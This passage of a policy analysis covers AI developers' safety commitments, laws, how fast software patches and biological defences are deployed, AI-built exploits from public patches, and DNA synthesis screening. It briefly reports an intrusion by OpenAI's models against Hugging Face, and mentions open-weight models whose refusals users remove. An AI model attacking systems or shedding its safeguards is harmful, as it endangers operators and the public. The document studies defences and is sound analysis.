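Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) warns that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement. Several replacements are on the way, and they differ in what they would prove.

The EU's rules apply whether or not a developer signs the code. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that, for signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the code. The code requires qualified outside evaluators for the most advanced models, unless the model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed or the developer cannot find any evaluators despite reasonable efforts. If enforcement works, outside testing would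 go from being a practice of four companies to a condition of selling in Europe.

American states have concentrated on making developers follow their own safety commitments. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. New York's comparable RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual audit from January 2028. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and must see unredacted documents. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the audit report.

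An Illinois audit would be much better evidence than a company's announcement. But it would test whether a developer had met the law's requirements for its framework, and a company with a vague framework could pass more easily than one with strict thresholds. The first audits will also start more than four years after Anthropic published the first policy.

The laws are weakest where the index shows the least adoption. California counts a developer as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million. If that revenue kept doubling every year, Z.ai wouldn't cross the threshold until 2028. The White House's voluntary programme for examining new models reportedly doesn't cover open-weight models. China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse, according to an expert cited by The Next Web. Europe's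 rules have the widest reach, but regulators can't use them to recall a model that people have already downloaded.

Laws seem to influence developers before anyone enforces them. The Future of Life Institute notes that five developers published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. A legal duty is also harder to abandon when a competitor pulls ahead, so a safety practice adopted under law should count as stronger evidence than the same practice adopted under a pledge.

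### What adoption would look like on an opening path

The clearest sign that the path is opening would be followers adopting verified safety methods within about six months of the leaders. Followers' capabilities now lag by roughly six months, so they would have each method by the time they had a model dangerous enough to need it. The standard should apply to every developer less than a year behind the frontier, including Moonshot and the other leading open-weight developers, because an attacker needs only one developer that hasn't adopted the methods. The most useful practice to track is outside testing before release, because outsiders can confirm that it happened and its benefits last after the weights are released.

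The path would be closing if the capability lag kept shrinking while adoption delays stayed above two years. It would be a stronger warning if a leading developer stopped using outside testers, or if any developer released the weights of a model with Mythos Preview's hacking ability without outside testing.

The current adoption of safety methods suggests that the distributed path is closing. Most of the developers closest behind the leaders lack published policies and named testers, and the leaders have loosened some of their own commitments. Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 is the main exception. Z.ai's next major release will show whether that was a new habit, particularly if the company names its testers and publishes their findings before anyone can download the model.

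## How fast cyber defences are deployed

Outside testing and withheld weights can delay the spread of a dangerous capability. Once it has spread, safety depends on the people who run the systems that attackers target. Their main defence against a software flaw is a patch, a change to the program that removes the flaw. AISI describes its estimated cyber lag of 4 to 7 months as preparation time for defenders with access to the best closed models.

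Whether that is long enough depends on the deployment time, which for a patch has four parts:

D = D_find + D_fix + D_ship + D_install.

To protect exposed machines from a software flaw, someone has to find the flaw, write a fix, release it and install it on those machines. The machines are no safer until the fix is installed, but most published figures are about finding flaws.

Defenders also face a second, much shorter deadline. A patch shows where the flaw was, so an attacker who studies it can work out how to break into machines that haven't installed it yet. This used to take scarce expertise. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had built eight working attacks from 18 recent Firefox patches, and eight from 21 patches to the core of Windows. According to SecurityWeek, it finished all the Windows attacks within 18 hours, before any device would have received the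 update. These were laboratory results, and a real campaign takes further work. But Digital Today reports that criminals have already attacked two open-source tools soon after their flaws became public, Langflow after 20 hours and Marimo after less than 10.

Defenders get an adaptation buffer of months once for each new capability, but the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and its installation, recurs with every release. A hospital could use the whole buffer well and still install next month's patch too late to prevent an attack.

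### How long each stage takes

Finding flaws has become the quickest stage. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that work with Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security bugs in Firefox 148, and work with Mythos Preview led to fixes for 271 in Firefox 150. Attackers still sometimes find a flaw first, and installing fixes quickly gives no protection until the vendor releases one. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) describes an espionage group that exploited a flaw in VMware vCenter, a widely used server-management product, for more than two months before a fix was available.

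Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that fixes for serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks on average to write. That average is almost certainly too low, because it leaves out the flaws that had not yet been patched. When Anthropic published the figure on 22 May, about six weeks after the project began, open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to them.

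How soon a finished fix ships depends on the developer's release schedule. On average, it waits half the interval between releases, or about two weeks for Microsoft's monthly updates. Developers can move faster in an emergency. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Oracle and the OpenJDK project shipped a fix for a serious Java flaw on the afternoon of 17 November, after the details had leaked. Operators then had to replace Java everywhere it runs, including inside packaged applications, and the usual scanning tools don't detect this flaw.

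Installation times vary the most. Typically, a Windows patch takes seven days to reach 90% of the devices in an organisation's update system, and the system forces a restart only on day 11. Browsers can be much quicker. In October, Chrome blocked a set of compromised security certificates within two hours of a report, while Hackaday expected other software to take far longer. Some equipment never gets a patch. SonicWall, for example, has told customers to replace its older Gen 6 firewalls.

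One place to start is the catalogue that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, keeps of flaws attackers are known to exploit. CISA sets deadlines for federal agencies to patch them, and gave agencies three days to fix one November flaw in OpenSSH, a remote-login program. By mid-November 2026 the catalogue held only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws made public that year, Hackaday reports. Even so, Verizon's 2026 breach study found that attackers got in through a software flaw in 31% of breaches, more than by any other route, according to Hive Security.

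An administrator can't patch the 200 flaws and ignore the rest, because CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue only after attackers have begun exploiting it. But the catalogue makes the workload more manageable. Microsoft had issued more than 5,100 security fixes by mid-November, compared with around 100 a month in 2025, and only 26 Microsoft flaws had entered the catalogue by late October.

### What Glasswing and Daybreak have found and fixed

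Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to use the buffer by giving defenders their strongest cyber models first, although this also means few organisations have those models. Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 with about 50 partners, including Cloudflare, Cisco and at least one bank. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced places for about 150 more organisations. In the first month or so, the original partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, mostly in their own software. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic didn't say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

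It does publish figures for open-source software, which it scans separately. OpenAI has a similar effort, Patch the Planet, within its wider Daybreak programme. Engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits work on it with OpenAI's models. OpenAI has promised that a human will review every finding before it reaches a maintainer (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The May figures below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026). The two OpenAI rows come from successive versions of its *Daybreak* page.

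| Programme and date | Projects | Flaws reported (Anthropic) or identified (OpenAI) | Patches accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 22 May | 281 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Anthropic, 2 November | 680 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| OpenAI, August | 41 | 858 | 143 | 17% |
| OpenAI, 1 November | 65 | 1,885 | 458 | 24% |

OpenAI's share is higher even though its total includes issues that nobody has validated yet. This is probably because its teams write and test patches themselves, so maintainers only have to review them. By November, maintainers had accepted 458 of the 661 patches offered. OpenAI also covers about a tenth as many projects, so each gets more attention.

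Both shares are rising, but the number of flaws Anthropic has reported that have no known patch also rose, from 1,499 in May to 4,458 in November. Over that period, Anthropic reported 3,491 more flaws and learned of 532 more patches. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

VulnCheck's independent count, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), compares 37,966 findings with only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. The count is lower than 629 probably mainly because the ledger gives details of a flaw only after its disclosure period has ended. The figure of 217 is surely too low, since VulnCheck's search found 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic.

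The number of flaws found also overstates how many are dangerous. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. Human reviewers can't keep up either. They had checked about 6,000 of some 29,000 candidates by October, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Anthropic then launched OSS Scanner, an opt-in service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of its 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as minor and had yet to assess nine.

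Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objects that Anthropic withholds the details and asks outsiders to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but as a result outsiders cannot check most of the findings until long after the buffer has ended.

### What share a buffer of four to seven months protects

Suppose defenders install a patch at a steady rate, so that a constant fraction of the remaining unprotected systems get it each day. The share protected after t days is

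P(t) = 1 − e^(−λt).

For Windows devices in a managed fleet, 90% coverage in seven days gives λ = ln(10)/7, or about 0.33 a day. After four months, practically all the devices have the patch. If every defence worked like this, even a one-month buffer would be more than enough for any flaw with a patch ready at the start.

The same formula gives a very different answer for a newly reported flaw in open-source software. Anthropic's backlog averaged about 2,980 unpatched reports over the 164 days from 22 May to 2 November, if it grew steadily, and maintainers patched 532. That gives

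λ = 532 / (2,980 × 164) ≈ 0.0011 a day,

or about 3.3% a month. By the end of a four-month buffer, maintainers would have patched 12% of flaws reported on its first day, and by the end of a seven-month buffer 21%.

Those are only patches in the original project. As eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* notes, Anthropic itself cautions that a patch there doesn't mean users have widely installed it. If a is the monthly rate of writing patches and b the monthly rate of installing them, the share protected after t months is

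P(t) = 1 − (b × e^(−at) − a × e^(−bt)) / (b − a).

Nobody has a good figure for b at a typical utility. With an invented average of three months to install (b = 1/3), the result is:

| Case | Protected after 4 months | Protected after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Managed Windows devices, patch ready on day one | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Open-source flaw reported on day one, patch written | 12% | 21% |
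| The same flaw, patch written and installed | 6% | 13% |

The open-source rows probably make patching of the most serious flaws look worse than it is. By May, maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws and only about 2% of the rest, so they seem to patch the worst first. Some reports are also mistaken and will never need a patch, and some fixes go unannounced. But even if all 629 patches known in November were for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed fewer than 40% of those flaws after more than five months.

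The buffer after Mythos Preview was a real test of how fast defences are deployed. It began in April and ended in August, when GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview's ability to build attacks from known flaws. By Garrity's count, fewer than a tenth of Anthropic's findings had reached a maintainer by early September. For the rest, the buffer ended before anyone who could write a fix knew about the flaw.

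### Large firms, volunteers and hospitals

Large software companies do much better because they can fix their own code. In three weeks, business customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 flaws with the help of Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. By November, Anthropic could count less than a third as many patched flaws across all its open-source reports, despite a stronger model and several more months. Mozilla, which publishes open-source software but has paid staff, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. The main obstacle in volunteer-run projects is therefore probably a shortage of labour rather than the code being open.

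Several maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Money could help, but the sums so far are modest. The Atlantic Council cites $12.5 million in grants from seven technology companies and divisions to help maintainers assess and repair flaws. Split evenly among the 680 projects that have received reports from Anthropic, the grants would give each about $18,000, which might pay for a few months of part-time work.

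Hospitals and utilities mostly run software that others write, so they can't use a model to fix it and have to wait for the vendor's patch. Then they have to install it without disrupting care or cutting off the water. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that staff often need to test patches for crashes, and that many fixes require downtime. A hospital may have to cancel appointments if it patches an imaging system during the day, but waiting for a quiet weekend uses up most of the patch gap.

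OpenAI is offering $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months to local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks, non-profits and maintainers. This is the largest attempt so far to reach the defenders that Glasswing mostly missed. But the $1 billion is the value of access to OpenAI's own products, and OpenAI doesn't report how many organisations have used it. A small water company may well end up with a longer list of problems and nobody to fix them. In August, OpenAI announced in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) that it would let security companies build the models into their services. That may do more for organisations like this, because they already pay someone else to look after their systems.

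Operators that can't patch quickly can still reduce the damage. Anthropic recommends multi-factor authentication, stricter default settings and detailed logs, which help even when a patch arrives late and also help against flaws that nobody has found yet. Patch counts leave out these protections, so they may understate how well some organisations that patch slowly are defended.

### Fixes that are public before they ship

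Open-source projects often publish a fix in their code before they send it to users. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and that the attacks needed only one click from the user. All Firefox users were exposed until the update containing the fix arrived, even those who install updates immediately.

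This result is worse for defenders than that of Anthropic's similar study in June, because anyone can download GLM-5.3, while the June study used a model available only to selected organisations. Mozilla has a paid security team and Firefox updates itself, so less well-run software may be at greater risk. The study doesn't show that criminals are doing the same thing at scale, but Help Net Security reports that Google has found at least one group that no longer needs a human to turn a newly released patch into an attack. $1,000 is also a small expense for a criminal group that hopes to reach millions of browsers.

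Releasing software every week instead of every four weeks cuts the average wait for a finished fix from 14 days to three and a half. Mozilla is shortening the interval between its minor releases, and the OpenSSH team has stopped saving up fixes to release together. But even a weekly schedule can leave a published fix unshipped for days, when a model can turn it into an exploit within hours, so it is safer to publish and ship a security fix on the same day.

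That is awkward for open-source projects, which depend on public review, because they would have to prepare fixes in private with fewer people checking them. Secrecy is also getting harder to keep. Details of serious flaws in PHP and then in Java leaked in successive months of autumn 2026, and both projects had to release their fixes early. According to *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026), even a rumour of a flaw may now be enough for someone with a good model to find it.

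Faster releases also shift work to the people who install them. When an update breaks something, administrators learn to wait before installing the next one. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, is testing how much risk customers will accept by letting them install AI-written security patches before its engineers have finished reviewing them. This could save days on each fix, but a hospital that must test every update itself would gain little.

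### Whether wide access helps defenders

In the best-known example of defence with an open-weight model, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 against the July attack by OpenAI's models, after American models had declined to help. OpenAI's own account, as reproduced by GRC, says Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. According to The Next Web, he replied that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

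The incident shows that open weights can be useful in an emergency. No developer could refuse the request or suspend the account, and a company can run such a model on its own machines without sending sensitive logs to anyone. It is weaker evidence that defenders need open weights in general. Anthropic and OpenAI both have schemes that give verified security staff access to models with fewer refusals, and a closed model from such a scheme might have worked just as well. However, an organisation would need to have registered before the attack, which many small ones won't have done.

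Wide access also makes finding flaws cheaper. In tests by the security company Semgrep, GLM-5.3 detected flaws about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 but cost $0.15 per genuine flaw instead of $1.04 (*GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*). Both models scored only about 24% on a measure that penalises missed flaws and false alarms. Followers are also doing some of the searching themselves. In August, Axios reported Z.ai's claim that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious.

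But finding flaws was already the quickest stage of defence. Models help attackers with both of their steps, finding one flaw and building an attack that uses it. Defenders must find the flaw too, but then they have to repair it, ship the repair and get it installed, and models have so far done little to speed up shipping and installation. Papadatos therefore seems right about the next few years, at least for institutions that take weeks or months to install a patch. Organisations like Mozilla, which can fix and ship quickly, probably gain more from wide access than they lose.

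The case for openness is stronger over a longer period. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports Mozilla's argument that attackers have long had an advantage because they can spend months looking for a single flaw. If machines make flaws easy to find, defenders can find and remove them too, and that advantage shrinks. This assumes that the supply of flaws is limited and that developers don't add new ones as fast as they remove old ones. The jump from 22 flaws to 271 is a reason for caution, because the earlier search, which used a weaker model, evidently missed most of them. If each new generation of models finds another large batch, defenders have to start again each time.

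Lawfare argues that freely available models are now so useful in attacks that limiting access to trusted users can no longer contain the danger. It says the same reasoning underlies a call by the Five Eyes intelligence alliance for organisations to prepare. On this view, early access for trusted users still has some value, but only if defenders finish installing the fixes before the next open-weight model is released.

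### Which measurements would show defence gaining

The share of serious flaws that maintainers patch within 90 days of a report would be a much better measure of whether defence is gaining than the number of flaws found, which rises whenever a better model arrives. Anthropic has the data to calculate this share for each month's reports, and publishing it would avoid the problem with the two-week average. If the share rose above 75% and the number of unpatched serious flaws fell for two quarters in a row, most repairs would be ready before a four-month buffer ended.

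The patch gap is best measured by comparing how long attackers take to turn a new fix into an attack with how long it takes for 90% of exposed systems to install it. Google's figures for individual attacks provide some of the data on attackers' speed. Anthropic's Windows figure covers installation, but only on devices in managed fleets, which are likely to belong to better-run organisations. Nobody seems to regularly publish installation times for hospitals, water companies or small local governments. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because a distributed path depends on these organisations too.

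Nor does anyone regularly estimate how many flaws remain. A method that ecologists use to count animals could give a rough answer. If two teams search the same program independently, find n₁ and n₂ flaws, and have m in common, the total is approximately

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

If one team found 100 flaws and another found 80, with 40 in common, together they would have found 140 different flaws out of an estimated 200. The estimate tends to be too low because both teams find the easy flaws, but a rising overlap would be a sign that fewer flaws remain to be found. There are already hints of this. The OpenSSH team has several times seen a researcher independently find a bug that AI tools had already identified, and duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic's long delay in reporting its findings could explain the increase in duplicates equally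 well, since other people had months to find the same flaws.

Breach data are the final test, though a slow one. Defence would be gaining if the share of breaches that start with a software flaw fell from 31% while the total number of breaches didn't rise. VulnCheck finds it reassuring that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. From that figure alone, we can't tell whether the flaws were never very dangerous or defenders fixed them in time.

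For now, defenders seem able to keep up where a well-funded developer controls both the fix and the update, as with browsers. The growing open-source backlog suggests that the path is closing for software that volunteers maintain, and a further fall in the cyber lag to three months would make this worse. The direction is unknown for hospitals and utilities. Vendors whose products check for updates already learn which versions their customers run, so they could publish how long each sector takes to install updates without naming any customer.

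## How fast biological defences are deployed

Biological defences are physical, so they spread far more slowly than software patches, which can reach millions of machines within hours. Somebody has to manufacture, ship and inject each dose of a vaccine, and an air filter protects only the people in the room where it is running. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a field guide for policymakers and funders, predicts that vaccines, antibody treatments and protective equipment will take years to develop and deploy, even if AI speeds up the research. Even in the Covid-19 vaccination campaign, the fastest in history, low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage.

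An adaptation buffer of four to seven months is too short for almost any biological defence that isn't already in place when the buffer opens. Useful indicators therefore have to measure readiness before an outbreak, but announcements about readiness are mostly about money. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, for example, will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab will use AI to speed up medical research and try to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The funding figures don't measure how much equipment and how many trained staff are in place, or how well both perform in a realistic trial.

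### How much AI helps novices in the laboratory

These defences need to be in place before AI lets untrained people do laboratory work that could produce a dangerous virus. Written tests suggested in early 2025 that this was close. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (cited in METR, 2026).

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI helps novices with hands-on laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together imitated producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless stand-in. The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters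 switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone, without instructions or training beyond safety and the use of AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference is well within the range expected by chance. Because so few people in either group succeeded, even a much larger difference could have arisen by chance. If AI had doubled the completion rate to 13%, a trial of this size would have missed the effect more often than not.

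Other measures in the trial favour AI slightly. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and it also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with a small hindrance as well as a large benefit. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

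One explanation for the weak result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain only through repetition, in which case better chatbots might not change much. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks and found another cause. One task began with a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with choosing the right materials. Their notebooks show that only 29 went on to use the right materials with the right method, and 12 of them completed the task. The success rate at the manual stage could therefore be as high as 41%, instead of the 21% that the original count implies.

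The 41% may overstate what novices can do, since those who planned well may also have been better with their hands. But many of the planning errors followed wrong advice from the models, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks, make a related argument from their laboratory experience. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* warns biosecurity professionals not to rely on inexperience to stop an attacker.

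No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared. Staff at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that helped pay for the 2025 trial, wrote in the field guide that the trial is more likely than not "the last null finding of its kind". That seems reasonable, though written tests also looked alarming before the first trial and predicted its laboratory results poorly.

### Developers' biological thresholds

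Newer models have continued to improve on the written tests. GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every human expert on all four knowledge benchmarks in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). One of the four, World-Class Bio, covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. The model scored 68% on it, about nine points above GPT-5.5. SecureBio's biologists found that the model gave experts meaningful help but still needed a person's judgement.

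Developers set thresholds for this kind of ability. OpenAI's safety framework rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to create a known biological threat, and "Critical" if it could help an expert to create a dangerous new one. Anthropic also separates known weapons from novel ones. Both companies tightened their safeguards in mid-2025 because they couldn't rule out that their newest models had reached the lower level. Hong's participants used models of that generation at about the same time and got no significant benefit on the main measure. A company may announce a crossed threshold only as a precaution, so the announcement is weak evidence that the deadline has arrived.

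Safeguards against biological misuse vary even among leading AI models. After GPT-5.6 Sol's limited release, SecureBio found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biological requests and answered 99% of safe ones. The best systems refuse more than 90% of high-risk requests. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. Outside scrutiny is also growing. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, SecureBio reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and calls its review the first of its kind.

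None of these safeguards will protect anyone from an open-weight model whose users have removed its refusals. If the six-to-seven-month lag estimated for open models' general ability also holds in biology, one could match GPT-5.6 Sol there around January 2027. Open models have already surpassed the models in the 2025 trial in general ability, so the trial's result is better evidence about today's open models than about next year's.

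### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Researchers buy made-to-order DNA from commercial suppliers or print it on benchtop machines in their own labs. To screen an order, the supplier compares it with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Sentinel Bio and its partners compared more than 200 points at which someone could interrupt an attempt to build a biological weapon, and found synthetic DNA the most promising. Screening delays an attack but doesn't protect people once one happens, so its value depends partly on what other defences get built in the meantime.

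The natural measure is the share of synthetic DNA suppliers that screen both orders and customers. IFP's field guide sets a target of more than 80% by 2030, and a separate target of 90% of suppliers identifying dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It gives no current figure for either. A 2025 study suggested that many suppliers had shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks, but other experts disputed its methods. The guide says several unpublished studies support the general conclusion that screening is inadequate. Outsiders can't check those studies, and the guide was written by people who campaign for mandatory screening, but they also have a good reason not to publish a list of weak points.

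Coverage and quality multiply each other. Let c be the share of suppliers that screen and e the chance that a screener catches a dangerous order. An order placed at random then succeeds with probability

s = 1 − c × e.

If a buyer who fails has a chance r of being free and willing to try again, the probability that the buyer eventually succeeds is

A = s / (1 − (1 − s) × r).

This is a simplified version of a model that Sentinel Bio built with the biotechnologist Rocco Casagrande. With r set at an invented 50%, it gives:

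| Suppliers that screen | Dangerous orders a screener catches | Chance that a malicious buyer eventually succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 90% | 71% |
| 80% | 50% | 75% |
| 80% | 90% | 44% |
| 100% | 90% | 18% |

Poor screening by 80% of suppliers is slightly less effective than good screening by 50%. The result also depends heavily on r, the chance that a refused buyer tries again. If nobody reports suspicious orders and refused buyers can keep trying, r approaches 1 and every persistent buyer eventually succeeds. If the police stop every buyer whose order is refused, a buyer's chance of success at the 2030 targets falls from 44% to 28%.

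ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* argues that one poorly regulated DNA supplier can defeat screening for everyone. IFP's guide disagrees and compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for tracking stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves couldn't tell which ones did. An attacker refused by a chatbot can try another model with almost no effort or risk, but a refused DNA order can leave a name and address with the police.

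The comparison works only while buyers can't tell which suppliers screen, so an auditor should publish the share of suppliers that pass without naming those that fail.

### From voluntary screening to legal duties

Until recently, screening of synthetic DNA orders was almost entirely voluntary. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who runs a company that sells synthetic DNA, complains that careful suppliers bear costs and delays while those that skip the checks may win the order. The largest cost is checking customers, and it is falling. One study cited by IFP estimated it at $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, while a typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210.

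The United States moved beyond voluntary screening on 5 November 2026, when the White House issued a national policy on synthetic DNA and RNA. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the rules. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesisers must not run any job that verified software hasn't authorised. NIST will also test suppliers with simulated dangerous orders, whereas the previous framework relied on suppliers' own assurances. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years.

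The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that serve both kinds of customer may well screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to start. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, includes reservations from two American biologists. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy applies to new benchtop machines and only encourages manufacturers to buy back old ones. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but isn't sure NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly.

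The previous American standard gives some reason for doubt. A stricter version was due on 13 October 2026. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that eleven days before the deadline, the government had still not issued the guidance suppliers needed to follow it. The new policy takes full effect only in October 2027. If an open-weight model does match GPT-5.6 Sol in January, the duty will arrive about nine months later.

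Congress could extend screening to all gene synthesis providers. A Senate bill from January 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to require it (Mondaq, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026), and the House has its own bill. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for such a law, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. NTI now hopes for a law early in the next Congress.

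Europe and New Zealand are at a similar stage. When IFP published its guide in June 2026, the EU had included screening in its proposed Biotech Act, the UK had made mandatory screening a priority in its biological security strategy, and New Zealand had introduced legislation, but none of them had a working mandate. American rules may have some effect abroad before those laws do. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) predicts that foreign suppliers will adopt screening to keep access to the American market. IFP's guide reports that at least one German company has already upgraded its screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants.

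Reaching 80% coverage would require suppliers in several countries to screen. About 33% of gene-length suppliers are in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the EU. If every supplier in all three screened, coverage would be 69%, and more than a third of suppliers elsewhere would have to join them to reach 80%. If every supplier outside China screened, coverage would be only 67%, so about two-fifths of Chinese suppliers would also have to screen to meet the target. Some of the leading Chinese suppliers already do so voluntarily, and ChinaTalk recommends putting the subject on the agenda of the coming talks between the United States and China.

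Screening may also become less effective as technology improves. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) concede that advances in biology and AI have weakened current methods within six months. They say Sentinel Bio would give screening less priority if it stopped working well enough. They are developing better software and are optimistic about it, but they know of nobody working full-time on securing benchtop machines, which their plan requires.

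### Detecting an outbreak early

If somebody releases a pathogen, the next defence is to detect it quickly. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar pathogens in wastewater or in samples from arriving travellers before doctors recognise a pattern among their patients. Unlike a test for one known virus, sequencing all the genetic material in a sample can in principle reveal a new pathogen, but it costs more and produces far more data to interpret.

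The best single measure is the number of days from the first infections to a confirmed alarm. Suppose infections double every T days, and a monitoring system notices the outbreak once a share p of the population has been infected. A more sensitive system that needs only the share q gives the alarm earlier by

T × log₂(p / q) days.

If an outbreak doubles every week, making detection ten times more sensitive raises the alarm about 23 days earlier. Slow laboratory work can cancel much of that gain. If a site takes one sample a week and gets the results ten days later, the average delay is 13.5 days, during which the outbreak grows almost fourfold.

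The number of monitoring sites is a poor measure of performance, even when reported with the share of the population they serve. Ten sites with daily sampling and fast results may give more warning than a hundred slow ones, if the ten are where an outbreak is likely to appear early. Detection also depends on how many people are tested. If one traveller in a thousand is infected, a programme that tests a thousand travellers has a 63% chance of detecting at least one infection, and one that tests three thousand has a 95% chance, assuming the laboratory never misses a pathogen that is present.

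Blind exercises could test how quickly laboratories detect a biological threat. Organisers could add a harmless marker to real samples without telling the laboratory, then record whether anyone raised the alarm and how long it took. NIST plans a similar test of DNA suppliers, using simulated orders. Governments could publish the median delay and the share of markers missed.

### Respirators and clean air

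Defences against airborne infection are especially useful for a distributed path because they work even when nobody knows which pathogen is spreading. A well-fitting respirator filters out a new virus as well as an old one. Ventilation and filters remove infectious particles from a room, and germicidal ultraviolet light inactivates them.

The basic unit for respirators is days of supply, which is the stock divided by daily use. A country with five million essential workers who each use one disposable respirator a day needs 450 million for 90 days. With reusable respirators, it needs about five million, plus spare filters. Either stock counts as installed capacity only if it hasn't expired and can reach the workers in time. A respirator's tested performance depends on fit, because air that leaks around the edge bypasses the filter.

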